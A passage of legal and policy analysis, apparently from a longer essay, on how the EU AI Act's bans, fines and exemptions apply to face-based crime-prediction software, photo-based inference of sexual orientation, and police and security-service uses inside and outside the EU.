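The first two bans cover selling a system for the purpose, putting it into service and using it. The heaviest fine for a company is 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

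Crime-prediction software like Harrisburg University's falls within the first ban. The Act's preamble refers to predicting "an actual or potential criminal offence", so a vendor could not easily avoid the ban by claiming to detect past crimes. The word "solely" leaves more room, because a police force could argue that it combined the face score with witness statements or other evidence about a particular crime. The exception would then apply only if those facts already connected the person with the crime, which comes close to requiring the independent check that a face score lacks.

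The second ban covers a program that labels individual men as gay from their photographs. Its exception for law enforcement is loosely worded, and a court may have to decide what the exception allows. The list of forbidden inferences does not include autism or any other medical condition, so the ban does not affect retinal screening.

The Act also exempts systems used only for scientific research and those used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Researchers can therefore still repeat Wang and Kosinski's study in the EU. A security service could claim the other exemption, which is more worrying because Kosinski and Wang warn of secret lists of suspects.

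The third ban does not apply to the Met, because Britain is outside the EU. In the case that Thompson and others brought, the court found the force's policy complied with human rights law. The countries that punish homosexuality with death are also outside the EU, and the Act does not clearly prevent a European company from selling them a program for use there.
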